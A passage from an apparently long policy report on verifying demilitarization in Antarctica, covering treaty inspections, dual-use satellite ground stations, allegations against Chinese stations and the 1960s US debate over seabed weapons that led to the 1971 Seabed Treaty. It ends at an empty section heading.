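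It is hard to say whether these visits made the Soviet Union more willing to accept inspection elsewhere, as Phleger had hoped. In *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, Press and McGee (2026) argue that Antarctica paved the way for the inspection rules in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let American inspectors into its missile sites, but this was 23 years after the first American inspection in Antarctica and under a very different leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The Antarctic example was therefore at most a small part of the reason.

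### Sixty inspections and several ways to count them

The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty had recorded 60 inspections by February 2020, according to CSIS, or about one a year since the treaty took effect. Twelve countries carried out inspections in the first three decades and 22 in the next three. The United States carried out the most, with 17. Britain took part in eight, seven of them with partners, but covered 138 sites, more than any other country.

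The Soviet Union opposed inspections generally, which probably made it reluctant to use its own right to inspect, although it must have been curious about American stations. Russia joined the United States for two inspections in 2012, when relations between the two governments were better. The American and Russian foreign ministries jointly led the first trip that January, according to the US State Department's *Antarctica* (2012). The State Department included the ban on military measures among the obligations the team would check. China carried out inspections in 1990 and 2015.

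American inspections have become less frequent. The United States carried out eight of the 13 inspections before 1985, or about one every two and a half years. From then until 2020 it carried out nine of 47, or about one every four years. CSIS calculates that only one American inspection since 2013 included national security officials, which it considers a lack of commitment. Inspections by other countries more than made up for the American decline, but many of them had less interest in looking for weapons than the United States did in 1964.

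Official American figures are two lower than the Secretariat's. HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica* (2020) reprints a State Department announcement that called the February 2020 visit the fifteenth American inspection of foreign research stations and the first since 2012. The White House's *Fact Sheet Biden Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Ensure Environmental Protections* (2024) also gives 15. None of these sources explains the difference.

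Both have a plausible explanation. The State Department may count the two joint trips by the United States and Russia as one inspection. The second trip was in December 2012, and a table based on the Secretariat's database lists the two countries under both 2012 and 2013. The State Department may also leave out a 2005 inspection of protected areas, because it counts only visits to foreign research stations.

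Inspection dates also differ between sources because the Antarctic summer runs across the new year. The 2017 table lists the last inspection of France's Dumont d'Urville station as 1994, while the Australian Antarctic Program gives 1995.

Joint inspections also make counting harder, because adding up national totals counts them more than once. In February 2005, a British, Peruvian and Australian team visited 14 working stations, eight closed ones and five historic sites, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. That single inspection covered 27 sites and counts toward the national totals of all three countries.

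The total of 60 is also out of date. Australia inspected two stations and a French supply ship in December 2023, and the United States carried out another inspection in January 2026, bringing the total to at least 62.

Inspectors have spread their visits unevenly. The seven claimants mostly inspect the areas they claim, which they know best and can reach most easily. Britain had gone outside its claim only twice, and Argentina and Chile never had. Australia is the main exception, having sent teams to the Ross Sea and the Antarctic Peninsula.

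Some stations go for decades without an inspection. A list published in 2017 by the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States showed that inspectors had last visited Argentina's Belgrano II in 1982 and Russia's Mirny in 1994. Nobody had ever inspected Kunlun, a Chinese summer station high on the ice sheet, or Progress, a Russian station that had opened in 1989 and operated all year. The joint American and Russian inspectors had visited the Chinese and Indian stations in the same area as Progress in 2012, but Progress was still on the 2017 list. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, calls inspections "notoriously infrequent" and complains that they have missed some of China's five stations. Australia reasonably argued in 2017 that inspectors should give priority to large stations over small summer camps, which justifies skipping many of the sites on the list but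 not Progress.

### The American visit to the Ross Sea in 2020

The best-documented recent inspection took place in February 2020, when an American team spent five days visiting sites on the Ross Sea coast. Muntean led the team and later described the inspection in detail for CSIS. The team included national security specialists from the State Department and the Coast Guard, and experts on polar operations and the environment from two science agencies. They traveled on the Coast Guard icebreaker *Polar Star*.

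In December 2019 the United States sent the other parties the inspectors' names and agencies but not their destinations. About 36 hours before reaching its first stop, South Korea's Jang Bogo station, the team told all three stations on its route that it was coming, a customary courtesy meant to avoid accidents and disruption. The later stations therefore had more than 36 hours to prepare. The Americans did not give this notice to New Zealand, which claims the land where all three stations stand. This showed that a territorial claim gives no control over inspections.

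The team visited five sites: Jang Bogo, Italy's Mario Zucchelli station, a runway that Italy was building nearby, a protected area, and a station that China was building on Inexpressible Island. The Americans had practical reasons to go as well as military ones. Planes that cannot land at McMurdo in bad weather have to fly back to New Zealand, and the Italian runway, 200 miles from McMurdo, might give them somewhere else to land. The United States also worried that neighboring stations would turn to McMurdo for help in an emergency.

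The inspectors had full access to each station. They found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, and reported "no violations of Treaty provisions reserving Antarctica solely for peaceful purposes." Italy and South Korea, both American allies, had military personnel at their stations, which the treaty allows if their work is peaceful. The inspectors found no military support personnel at the Chinese site, according to AccuWeather.

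The inspectors' main criticisms of China had nothing to do with weapons. They encouraged the Chinese to communicate more with the Italian and South Korean stations in case of an emergency, and "strongly encouraged" China to submit the final environmental evaluation for the new station. The inspection may have helped, but China didn't complete the evaluation until October 2021, four years after construction began in 2017.

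Australian inspectors had already visited Jang Bogo and Inexpressible Island on January 5, about a month before the Americans. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, these were the first inspections of either site. Two national teams had therefore seen the Chinese project, which makes it less likely that something large went unnoticed.

The American inspectors who visited in 2020 saw a construction site. China opened the finished station, Qinling, on February 7, 2024. The inspection is good evidence that China was not building an obvious military base, but it could not cover equipment China has installed since the visit.

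### The American visit of January 2026

The next American inspection came six years later, after the United States had seemed to be losing interest. The country had submitted no discussion papers to the 2025 Consultative Meeting in Milan, Daily Maverick reported, after providing more than a tenth of the working and information papers a year earlier.

On January 22, 2026, the State Department announced that American officials had completed an unannounced inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, a rocky stretch of coast in East Antarctica. Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, calls it the sixteenth American inspection, which fits the State Department's count. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence...* notes that Russia's Progress, China's Zhongshan, India's Bharati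 and Australia's Law stations are all in this area. One team could therefore inspect stations run by two rivals, an ally and India without crossing the continent.

The stated purpose of the inspection was to check compliance with the bans on military activity and mining, and with the rules on safe operation and scientific research. China Decoded, a Newsweek newsletter, called the visit rare and linked it to American nervousness about China's expansion in Antarctica. Including Australia made the trip look less like an operation against China and Russia. New Zealand's visit to McMurdo had a similar effect in 1963.

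The United States submitted a report to the Consultative Meeting in Hiroshima that May. Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* records that the parties welcomed it and names the four countries whose stations the team had visited. Neither the communiqué nor Muntean's account of the January announcement describes any findings. Neither mentions a violation, but this is weaker evidence than the 2020 report's statement that the team had found none. "Welcomed" is standard diplomatic language and does not mean that China and Russia agreed with everything in the report.

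Muntean argues that the visit shows that the treaty gives the United States "significant oversight and deterrence benefits." The visit does show that an administration skeptical of many international agreements still found this one useful, and that a surprise visit to Russian and Chinese stations was possible during the war in Ukraine. The claim about deterrence is harder to accept, because a government planning something forbidden in 2020 could have correctly expected, based on the American record, several years without an American visit.

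### Advance notification

Inspectors can visit only a few stations in a season, so advance notification was supposed to cover the rest. For many years governments gave notice of their expeditions, stations and military personnel through diplomatic notes. In 2012 the Consultative Meeting decided to use a website, the Electronic Information Exchange System, and the parties agreed to report some other things there too, such as research rockets.

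The new system has not worked well. According to CSIS, only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had submitted an annual report in each of the ten years before the 2023 meeting, and the number submitting had fallen by 20 percent over that decade. Many of the reports were incomplete. China filed no reports for 2017 to 2022, but later filed them for its two most recent seasons.

China was the most important of the many countries that fell behind on their reports. The Secretariat found that almost no party reported on military personnel and equipment, the information that matters most for arms control, even though the treaty itself requires it. The United States and its allies are presumably among those leaving it out. Parties may have sent a few of the missing reports as diplomatic notes instead, which would satisfy the treaty's wording but not the 2012 decision.

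The gap makes inspections less useful. The American inspectors in 2020 studied the exchange system before they traveled, but China had filed no annual reports for the years when it was building on Inexpressible Island. They did have other information, including a draft environmental evaluation from 2018. An inspector cannot treat undeclared soldiers as suspicious when hardly any country declares them. CSIS does not say whether Italy and South Korea had declared the military personnel the Americans met in 2020.

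Governments probably fail to report for several reasons. Filling in the forms is dull work for small polar agencies, and a government that skips a year faces no penalty. Some governments may also have things they would rather not list. A missing report does not show which reason applies, which is partly why widespread neglect makes deliberate concealment easier.

The Hiroshima meeting, held from May 11 to 21, 2026, discussed changes to the exchange system and adopted a resolution recommending that governments "redouble efforts" to use it. Consultative Meeting resolutions are not legally binding, but this one repeats an obligation the parties have had under the treaty since 1961. The communiqué mentions no deadline or penalty. The reports for the 2026–27 season will be the first real test of whether the resolution has any effect.

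Even so, it was one of the few things the meeting could agree on. China and Russia blocked a proposal to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, although most parties strongly supported it, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. The meeting also turned down Canada, Belarus and Turkey as new Consultative Parties. In a longer version of the story, Adnkronos (2026) reports that Ukraine accused Russia of detaining a Ukrainian scientist and demanded the scientist's release, and that Russia disputed the claim. The chairman, Hideki Uyama, said afterwards that nobody could deny that geopolitical rifts had affected the meeting.

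The parties published the minutes in less than a month, faster than usual, after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea campaigned for openness (Walters, 2026, *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released in record time*). The meetings remain closed to journalists.

### What a short summer visit can detect

Inspections are best at detecting the dangers that worried governments in 1959. A missile base would need heavy construction, fuel, guards and regular supply ships, and nobody could clear all that away in 36 hours. The same is true of a fortified airfield or a large store of explosives. Satellite pictures also help because they can show new buildings in any season. In the 2017 discussion, Australia suggested using them to plan inspections, and an environmental coalition suggested comparing photographs taken over time.

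Inspection is much less useful for finding out how people use equipment they are allowed to have. A visitor can photograph an antenna and ask the operator about it, but cannot learn in a few hours where the data will go next month. A station could also put away a small device or delete files during the customary notice period. The United States and the environmental coalition insisted in 2017 that states keep the option of arriving without warning, but most stations do get notice, for safety reasons, according to Press and McGee.

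Visits have also become shorter. The US State Department's *United States Antarctic Inspection Team 2006* (2006) covers almost three weeks, from November 12 to December 1, while the 2020 team had five days. Inspectors tend to come in summer. All the dated visits by American and Australian teams since 2006 fell between November and February, and for much of the rest of the year a small crew can expect no outsiders. Argentina argued in 2017 that such short visits were very unlikely to detect environmental damage that builds up slowly, and recommended long-term monitoring. The same reasoning applies to detecting changes in how a station uses its equipment.

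Language is another difficulty. France and the United States thought at least one inspector should speak the station staff's language. A team without such an inspector depends on whichever staff member speaks English, and is unlikely to understand the labels on a control panel.

Tony Press, who used to run the Australian Antarctic Division, and Jeffrey McGee, a professor of Antarctic law, defend the system on different grounds. They describe inspection and reporting as sources of mutual assurance, meaning that each government sees enough of what the others are doing to feel safe keeping the rules itself. On this view, inspectors don't need to catch every hidden device, as long as states keep admitting them and a refusal would cause alarm. Even countries that deeply distrust each other have kept admitting inspectors, which is far more than the Seabed Treaty requires of them.

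This argument works well for bases and weapons, because a state has little reason to build a costly base in Antarctica if it can check that its rivals have not built one. It is less convincing for dual-use equipment, because a government may feel assured by a visit that could not have found the problem. Press and McGee mention the criticism that inspectors cannot detect dual-use technology or covert militarization, but choose not to debate it. They propose more inspection from the air, which would let countries without large polar fleets take part and would reach more of the remote stations. Inspectors can spot an unreported building or runway from the air but cannot establish what an antenna is for.

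CSIS recommends that the United States inspect stations every three to five years, share more of the work with other countries, and compare what its inspectors see with what the stations' owners have reported. It also suggests that the United States consider proposing new entries in the exchange system if the existing rules on military equipment do not produce enough information about telescopes, telecommunications and satellite ground equipment. The United States could inspect more often without other countries' agreement, but new reporting requirements would need a consensus that included China and Russia.

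## Satellite stations, soldiers and other disputed activity in Antarctica

Most arguments about military activity in Antarctica now concern antennas, because inspectors struggle to determine what an antenna is for. China, India, Norway, Russia, South Korea and the United States all have satellite ground equipment on the continent. None of it is a weapon, but some of it could help armed forces elsewhere. Whether the treaty permits that help depends on how one reads Article I, which bans "any measures of a military nature." The negotiators agreed on those words two years after the launch of the first satellite but did not mention satellites.

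### Why armed forces want antennas near the pole

Many satellites that photograph the Earth, track the weather or monitor the oceans pass close to both poles on every orbit. Each orbit takes roughly 100 minutes, so a satellite completes about 14 a day. Because the Earth turns beneath the satellite, a ground station in Beijing or Washington is within range on only a handful of those orbits, while a station on the Antarctic coast is within range on nearly all of them.

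An antenna in Antarctica can get satellite data to its owner sooner. Suppose a satellite photographs a group of warships in the southern Indian Ocean. It can send the pictures down to the Antarctic station within minutes, and the station can forward them through a communications satellite. Otherwise the satellite may have to store them for hours, until it passes over its owner's territory. Scientists studying a glacier can usually wait that long, but a navy often can't, since a warship traveling at 20 knots covers 100 nautical miles in five hours. India's Bharati station has long sped up the delivery of data from civilian satellites in this way, according to the Lowy Institute's *As China's space technology advances, Antarctica's relevance may be frozen out*.

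Navigation satellites need ground stations to check their positions and clocks. A receiver in a phone, a ship or a missile calculates its own position from the satellites' signals, and it will be less accurate if its information about where each satellite is or what time its clock shows is wrong. Operators check this information with reference stations, which are receivers at precisely surveyed locations. If the signals put a reference station three meters from where it really is, the operator can work out the error and correct it for all users. The corrections are better when the stations are spread around the world, and the far south has little land except Antarctica.

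The United States has a global navigation system (GPS), as do Russia (GLONASS), China (BeiDou) and the European Union (Galileo). China had a military reason to build its own. In the 1990s its army fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait and lost track of them when its access to GPS was disrupted, according to The Strategist's *How China's military plugs into the global space sector*. China announced BeiDou soon afterwards and completed it in June 2020.

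Chinese stations in Antarctica also have no lease that a government could end. By contrast, Sweden's state-owned space company, which had helped China communicate with its satellites, declined to renew the contracts in 2020, citing changes in geopolitics, according to Woo's (2023) Reuters report, *China Will Use Antarctica For Its Ocean Monitoring Satellites*.

The military value of these sites may be falling. BeiDou now has more stations in Africa and South America, according to the Lowy Institute article, and China's newer ocean satellites could probably send their data home through relay satellites instead of antennas on the ice. Chinese satellite internet has also reached the continent. *China Tests Its Own Internet in Arctic Ice* (Teige, 2026) describes a trial, reported by China's state news agency in October 2026, in which a video call linked a research ship in the Arctic with an Antarctic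 station. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, however, describes Chinese research facilities as important to the country's space rivalry with the United States. A military planner would probably want both relay satellites and ground stations, because satellites can fail or come under attack.

### BeiDou equipment and the antennas at Zhongshan

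In November 2014, China's state news agency announced that the country's next Antarctic expedition would build its first BeiDou facility in Antarctica (SatNews, 2014). GPS World's *China Plans BeiDou Ground Station in Antarctica* reported that the facility would be at Great Wall Station, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, and would include receivers and a reference station. The project's leader, Wu Xuefeng, said the facility would make the whole BeiDou system more precise and China's Antarctic mapping more independent.

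The evidence about other Chinese stations is weaker. In 2022 the US Department of Defense reported that Great Wall, Zhongshan, Kunlun and Taishan can all operate as BeiDou reference stations, according to The Soufan Center's *A Geopolitical Blindspot* (2026). That claim concerns only the stations' capabilities. The department also inferred a motive, judging that China's use of dual-use technology in Antarctica was "likely intended, at least in part," to improve the abilities of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army.

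In February 2023 Chinese state media announced new antennas at Zhongshan station, in East Antarctica, to serve satellites that observe the ocean. In *China to build satellite ground station in Antarctica for ocean observation*, a report for the state-run Global Times, Fan (2023) writes that the purpose is to develop the marine economy. A project team had spent 47 days at the station in 2018, choosing sites for the antennas and cables. Woo reported that the contract was worth about $6.5 million and that drawings in another state publication showed four antennas.

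Woo's report, relying on China Space News, names the China Aerospace Science and Technology Group as the builder, while Fan's names the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC). Fan is probably right, since the information came from CASIC. The difference matters because the US government has designated CASIC a military entity, which CSIS's *Frozen Frontiers* cites as a reason for suspicion. But a defense contractor can build a civilian antenna, and large aerospace companies in most countries do both military and civilian work.

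CSIS found no new antennas at Zhongshan in the satellite images it examined for that 2023 study, but it suggested that the station could collect intelligence on foreign forces in the Indian Ocean, including the American and British base on Diego Garcia. Diego Garcia is nearly 7,000 kilometers north of Zhongshan and far below its horizon, so the station could not listen in directly. It could only receive data that Chinese satellites had collected as they passed over the base, as could any other ground station those satellites pass over.

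### What China is building at Qinling

China's plans for Qinling, the Ross Sea station that American inspectors saw under construction in 2020, include a satellite ground station. A CSIS study argued that the location might let China intercept Australian and New Zealand communications and pick up telemetry, the technical data a rocket transmits in flight, from launches in both countries. *China's New Antarctic Research Station Renews Concerns About Potential Security Threats* (Yang, 2024) reports that Brian Hart, who co-wrote the study, later described the antennas as the main dual-use concern at Qinling but also said that Chinese scientists were doing legitimate work that nobody should curtail.

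Claire Young, a former Australian government analyst, doubts that Qinling would be much use for listening. In the Lowy Institute's *China has a fifth station in Antarctica*, she points out that many countries in Southeast Asia and the Pacific are closer to Australia and that a growing number of Chinese satellites fly directly over it. These are good reasons to think China did not build Qinling mainly to spy on Australia. But Young accepts that a ground station there would have some military benefit, because it would slightly improve the accuracy of China's maritime reconnaissance satellites, which find and follow ships.

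Construction has been slow enough for outsiders to follow. CSIS's *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station* used satellite images to show a large framework going up in the zone that Chinese planning documents set aside for research, observation and satellite antennas. The purpose of some smaller foundations nearby was unclear. The station also has a telescope with possible military uses, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *President Trump Wants Greenland. Why Not Antarctica?*.

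The current expedition is due to complete Qinling's main building and communications systems before returning to China in April 2027, according to Xinhua's *China kicks off 43rd Antarctic scientific expedition* (2026). CGTN's *China's Xuelong arrives in Antarctica for 43rd scientific expedition* (2026) reports that one of the expedition's icebreakers reached the waters near Zhongshan on December 1 with more than 2,100 tonnes of supplies.

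Some other accusations against Chinese stations are weak. One is that the telescope at Kunlun, high on the ice sheet, could help China target American satellites. The Lowy Institute article notes that Kunlun depends on Australian scientific equipment for its electricity and satellite link in winter, which would be unusual for a secret weapons program. Another is that lasers for studying the atmosphere could blind satellites. That would take much more power or accuracy than a civilian instrument has, and inspectors could notice the difference.

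### Russian, Norwegian and American equipment

Russia had three GLONASS ground stations in Antarctica when GPS World reported on China's plans. These stations do the same kind of work as a reference station for China's BeiDou system. GLONASS also serves the Russian armed forces as well as civilians, so any legal objection to China's equipment would apply to Russia's too. CSIS listed all four global navigation systems, including GPS, among the equipment in Antarctica that it thought the American government should study more closely.

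Most of the claims about Chinese antennas in Antarctica are about what they could do. The best evidence that a security agency has used a ground station there concerns TrollSat, a set of antennas at Norway's Troll station. Some critics say TrollSat breaches the treaty. According to GPS World, the Norwegian writer Bård Wormdal found that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had used it. The agency is part of the Defense Department and analyzes satellite images for the armed forces and intelligence services. It also makes maps and nautical charts, so its use of TrollSat does not prove that the data had a military purpose.

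Wormdal also criticized the BeiDou plan, arguing that the Chinese military wanted to use the system to guide missiles and that an Antarctic base would make it more reliable. Few others in this debate have held a NATO member and China to the same standard.

Young notes that the United States has ground stations in Antarctica too. McMurdo gets internet service from Starlink, a commercial satellite network whose parent company also sells communications to the American military. Western analysts treat this sort of connection as suspicious when the company is Chinese, though it does not make the McMurdo terminal military equipment. Chen Hong, who directs an Australian studies center in Shanghai, told the Global Times, without giving an example, that the United States has long seen Antarctica as a strategic base and wants research there that it can apply directly to military purposes.

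### Soldiers who are there openly

Several countries openly use their armed forces to supply Antarctic stations. The American operation is called Deep Freeze. Each year the Coast Guard icebreaker *Polar Star* cuts a channel through the frozen Ross Sea so that cargo ships can reach McMurdo. Coast Guard Academy students describe this work in *No Time for the Cold Shoulder* (Duclos-Orsello, Mendoza and colleagues). CSIS has urged the government to pay for new cargo planes for the 109th, an Air National Guard unit that supplies remote polar stations.

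South American forces are expanding their operations. In the 2024–25 season an Argentine military transport plane landed for the first time on a new airstrip at Petrel Base, according to the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy. Chile's new naval icebreaker made its first Antarctic voyage that season, and a Brazilian navy ship crossed the Antarctic Circle for the first time. Petrel is in the area that Argentina, Britain and Chile all claim. Supply flights are lawful, but an airstrip that takes military transports would also be useful if the treaty collapsed.

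These governments disclose their soldiers' presence mainly through press releases and photographs, and seldom through the official exchange system, where the other parties would look.

### The allegation about undeclared Chinese personnel

In January 2026, around the time of the American inspection in the Larsemann Hills, Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, told a reporter that the Trump administration believed China was militarizing some of its Antarctic bases. He said these bases housed undeclared members of the People's Liberation Army and probably of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The reporter noted in Newsweek's *Pole to Pole* that Gray offered no evidence.

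The accusation had already appeared in December 2021, when an article published by American Global Strategies (2021), a consulting firm, said that growing numbers of Chinese officers were serving at research stations and that China had violated the treaty by not reporting them. It also said that they had helped install a radar that could interfere with American satellites in polar orbit. The article attributed these claims to press reports and to scholars such as Anne-Marie Brady, a New Zealand political scientist. The American Foreign Policy Council has published a similar account. Because such articles draw on the same small body of earlier work, or do not give their sources, they add little independent support for what Gray said.

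If Gray is right but the soldiers were doing peaceful work, China's only breach would be its failure to report them, which many other countries share. The duty to report covers "military personnel", so it arguably would not apply to a civilian intelligence officer posing as a technician. The officer's activities at the station could still violate Article I.

Gray may have seen classified information that supports the claim, but outsiders cannot check this. The American inspectors who visited Zhongshan that month included Department of Defense representatives, and no public account of the visit describes undeclared soldiers. This is weak evidence against the allegation, because the visit covered only one of China's five stations and soldiers in civilian clothes are hard to identify.

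China denies doing anything improper. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington said its activities were "consistent with the stipulations of the Antarctic Treaty System," the Modern War Institute reported. When Qinling opened in 2024, the Foreign Ministry said China had built and was running it "in full compliance with international rules and procedures," according to Yang. The Chinese ambassador to Australia told an Australian broadcaster, "We are open, we are transparent," a claim that is hard to reconcile with the years in which China filed no annual reports.

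Chinese military writing also makes outsiders suspicious. CSIS reports that a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University calls the mixing of military and civilian work "the main way for great powers to achieve a polar military presence." The book also recommends using the armed forces to support polar research, which Article I allows. It shows that influential Chinese officers see military value in research stations, which makes the official denials less reassuring, although the textbook is not an order and discusses the great powers in general.

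### New stations in Marie Byrd Land

In March 2025 China and Russia separately announced plans to build in Marie Byrd Land, a part of West Antarctica that no country claims. China wants a station for 25 people at Cox Point, to be finished in 2027. Russia plans to reopen Russkaya, a station 11 miles away that closed in 1990, and to build another station and a runway for long-haul aircraft. CSIS considers it highly probable that the two governments coordinated, because of the timing and the short distance between the sites.

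The Chinese station would operate only in summer, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Call for public comment on proposed construction and operation*. China's draft environmental evaluation describes research on the atmosphere, the oceans and the stability of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Studying the ice sheet is a plausible reason to build there, since scientists worry about how much it will add to sea levels.

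China's interest in the area is also more than a decade old. The Polar Research Institute of China's *Proposed Construction and Operation of a New Chinese Research Station* (2014) lists three locations around the Ross Sea region that China considered for the station that became Qinling. One was near Cape Burks in Marie Byrd Land, where Russkaya stands. The location therefore cannot be simply a product of the closer partnership between China and Russia since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although the partnership may explain why both countries are acting now.

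The 2027 date looks ambitious. According to Xinhua, the current expedition will survey and map sites for supporting facilities at "a prospective new research station." The report does not name the place, but Cox Point is the only new station China is known to have proposed. If the teams are still surveying in the summer of 2026–27, the station is unlikely to open before late 2027, when the next summer begins.

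Both projects are legal. No authority has to approve a station, although the builder must assess its environmental effects. CSIS sees them as part of each country's effort to have a station in all seven claimed sectors and the unclaimed one. The United States has a similar presence through one station at the South Pole, where the claims meet. Donald Rothwell, an Australian professor of international law, told Yang that the spread of Chinese stations raises the question of whether China might one day make a territorial claim. Article IV rules out new claims while the treaty is in force. But a Chinese station on land claimed by another country shows that the claimant does not control it.

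For arms control, the Russian runway is the most important part of the plans. A long-haul airfield can receive research cargo or troops, a problem Admiral Burke raised with American planners in 1958. Satellite images could show how many aircraft were on the runway, but getting inspectors to the site would be harder. The United States announced in December 2025 that it was withdrawing its last dedicated Antarctic research ship, and its inspectors relied on Australia and New Zealand for transport in January 2026, according to the Modern War Institute.

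### Whether helping a military satellite breaks Article I

A strict reading of Article I starts from its opening words, which reserve Antarctica for peaceful purposes only. Muntean, writing for CSIS, reads the article very broadly, treating military measures as just one example of the uses it rules out. On this reading, an antenna could be prohibited even though it is not a weapon, just as a military base would be prohibited even if it held no guns. The exception for soldiers doing peaceful work also suggests that the purpose of an activity matters more than the type of equipment. By the same logic, a civilian antenna that passed instructions to a missile would be unlawful. Muntean does not say that existing ground stations break the treaty, and recommends only that the United States find out more about them.

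Under Young's permissive reading of the treaty, satellite links and accurate positions are acceptable because they help scientists and supply crews, even if a military also gains from them. Pilots need navigation signals to land in bad weather, and glaciologists use them to measure how fast the ice is moving. Any military use happens elsewhere, when a ship or missile thousands of kilometers away picks up a signal that an Antarctic station helped to correct.

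The strict reading, taken to its limit, would ban much ordinary science. The Modern War Institute argues that Antarctic data help the US Defense Department assess climate risks, plan coastal bases and forecast conditions for moving troops and equipment by sea. If any benefit to a military made an activity unlawful, weather stations and tide gauges would also be unlawful, which nobody has proposed.

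State practice also supports the permissive reading. Under international law, the way parties apply a treaty can guide its interpretation if it shows that they agree on what the treaty means. Countries from rival camps have run ground stations in Antarctica for years. But this shows agreement only on uses that the other parties knew about, not on secret military traffic through an antenna that its owner described as a research tool.

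Whether a station is lawful therefore depends largely on how it is used. A BeiDou or GPS reference station is probably lawful, because it improves a service that everyone in Antarctica relies on. An antenna that downloads ocean temperatures is probably lawful too, even if the owner's navy later uses the data to hide submarines. Intercepting another country's military communications is much harder to defend, because it does nothing for science or for the safety of the people at the station. Relaying targeting data to a weapon would be the clearest violation, because the station would then be used in an attack. Young thinks this last use is unlikely and routine checks of a satellite's position are much more likely, but notes that people call both "control".

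One antenna could do all four jobs, and a government could switch between them by changing software or sending the data to a different office. The strict reading may be the better one for eavesdropping and targeting, but other countries could rarely prove that either was happening.

They also have little wish to try. Young doubts that a piece of dual-use equipment gives its owner a military advantage large enough to justify putting the whole treaty system at risk with a formal accusation. One reason is that the United States, Norway, India and South Korea have ground stations of their own. If the United States accused China of using an Antarctic antenna to serve its military, China could raise an American intelligence agency's activities at Troll in response.

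## The 1971 bargain that kept nuclear weapons off the seabed

The Seabed Treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction and the facilities built for them, so it avoids most of the arguments about dual-use equipment that arise under the Antarctic Treaty. The United States insisted on this narrow ban because it had microphones on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines, and its military leaders also wanted to keep the option of putting missiles there. They had no plans to do so, which is why critics could call the treaty empty.

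### Missiles and mines for the ocean floor

American engineers were designing missiles for the seabed by 1962. That year the defense contractor General Dynamics made a film about Orca, a ballistic missile in a capsule on the ocean floor, according to *ORCA Missile System / Project Sunrise*, a post by Boxman on a forum about unbuilt weapons. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), a review of thirty ways to protect long-range missiles from a Soviet first strike, gives a more reliable description. The capsule would lie dormant, anchored to the seabed near the coast, until it received a sonar command. It would then float to the surface and shed its top, and the missile would launch.

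General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described four other designs when President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers met in May 1968 to discuss a seabed ban, according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*. "Turtle" would crawl along the bottom or sit on it. "Sinbad" was a three-section submersible whose middle section would stay on station while the ends provided transport and support. "Rocksite" would keep missiles in tunnels. The "ULM" was a missile-carrying submarine, the forerunner of today's Trident boats. None of the four was in the Pentagon's five-year program, and only the submarine was ever built.

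Nuclear mines would have been much simpler. Edward Wenk, a White House adviser on marine science, thought a country with only a few nuclear weapons, such as China, might find crude mines on the seabed useful. Paul Nitze, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that countries did not ordinarily lay mines in peacetime and that the treaty would be ineffective in wartime.

### Why submarines looked better

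In November 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a secret study, STRAT-X, of how American missiles could survive a Soviet attack. According to Grier's *STRAT-X* (2010), the study looked at about 125 basing ideas in nine months and examined nine of them in some detail. These included silos, tunnels, trucks, canals and surface ships, but no missiles fixed to the seabed. The underwater candidate was a large, slow submarine that relied on being quiet. In one volume of the study, a fictional adviser in Moscow describing the Soviet response admitted that finding such submarines was "indeed a difficult problem."

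Unlike a submarine, a capsule cannot move away if an enemy comes close, and it has no crew to look after the missiles. The Department of Defense concluded that nobody could check whether an Orca missile still worked without giving away its position, and that enemy ships could find the capsules with sonar. An enemy that found one could destroy or capture it. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, had raised the problems of theft and accidental triggering in 1968, and doubted that the United States would want many nuclear weapons lying far from its shores.

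Cost was another argument against putting weapons on the seabed. Nitze (1968), in *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)*, enclosed a list of points on which the Pentagon and the other agencies agreed, including that most fixed systems at sea would cost more than either submarines or missiles on land. The 1980 review listed low cost as an advantage of Orca, but the comparison was with a plan to build 4,600 missile shelters in the American West.

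The technology was also immature. Nitze told the May 1968 meeting that the United States could reach a depth of 4,000 feet by 1969. Wenk pointed out that this referred to one small experimental submarine, which had cost $60 million, and that a working weapons system would cost enormously more.

### Malta's initiative and the American response

The diplomacy began with a dispute over resources. In August 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes and using its wealth for everyone's benefit. That December the General Assembly set up a committee to study the idea, according to a Federation of American Scientists history of the treaty. Questions about weapons went to a separate body in Geneva, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly.

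By the spring of 1968 the Soviet Union was calling for complete demilitarization of the seabed. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to counter with a narrower American proposal. He told the May meeting that non-armament was usually much easier to achieve than disarmament, and that the best defense against other countries' proposals was a good American one. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, made the second argument to the Pentagon. He wrote in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach)* that with its own proposal, the United States would have some chance of steering the debate toward "an outcome we could live with."

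Nitze was unconvinced because he thought the sea was a better place for American weapons than for Soviet ones. The Soviet Union had more land on which to spread out its missiles, while the United States had better access to the oceans. He also saw an advantage in keeping weapons away from cities. Secretary of State Dean Rusk answered that the Soviets would aim at American cities wherever the United States put its missiles. He said both countries already had enough weapons to destroy each other, and seabed missiles would be a futile and very expensive addition.

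Johnson sided with Foster in part. In July 1968 he asked the Geneva committee to work toward a ban on weapons of mass destruction on the seabed, but he left office before the committee took it up.

### What the Joint Chiefs thought the ban would cost

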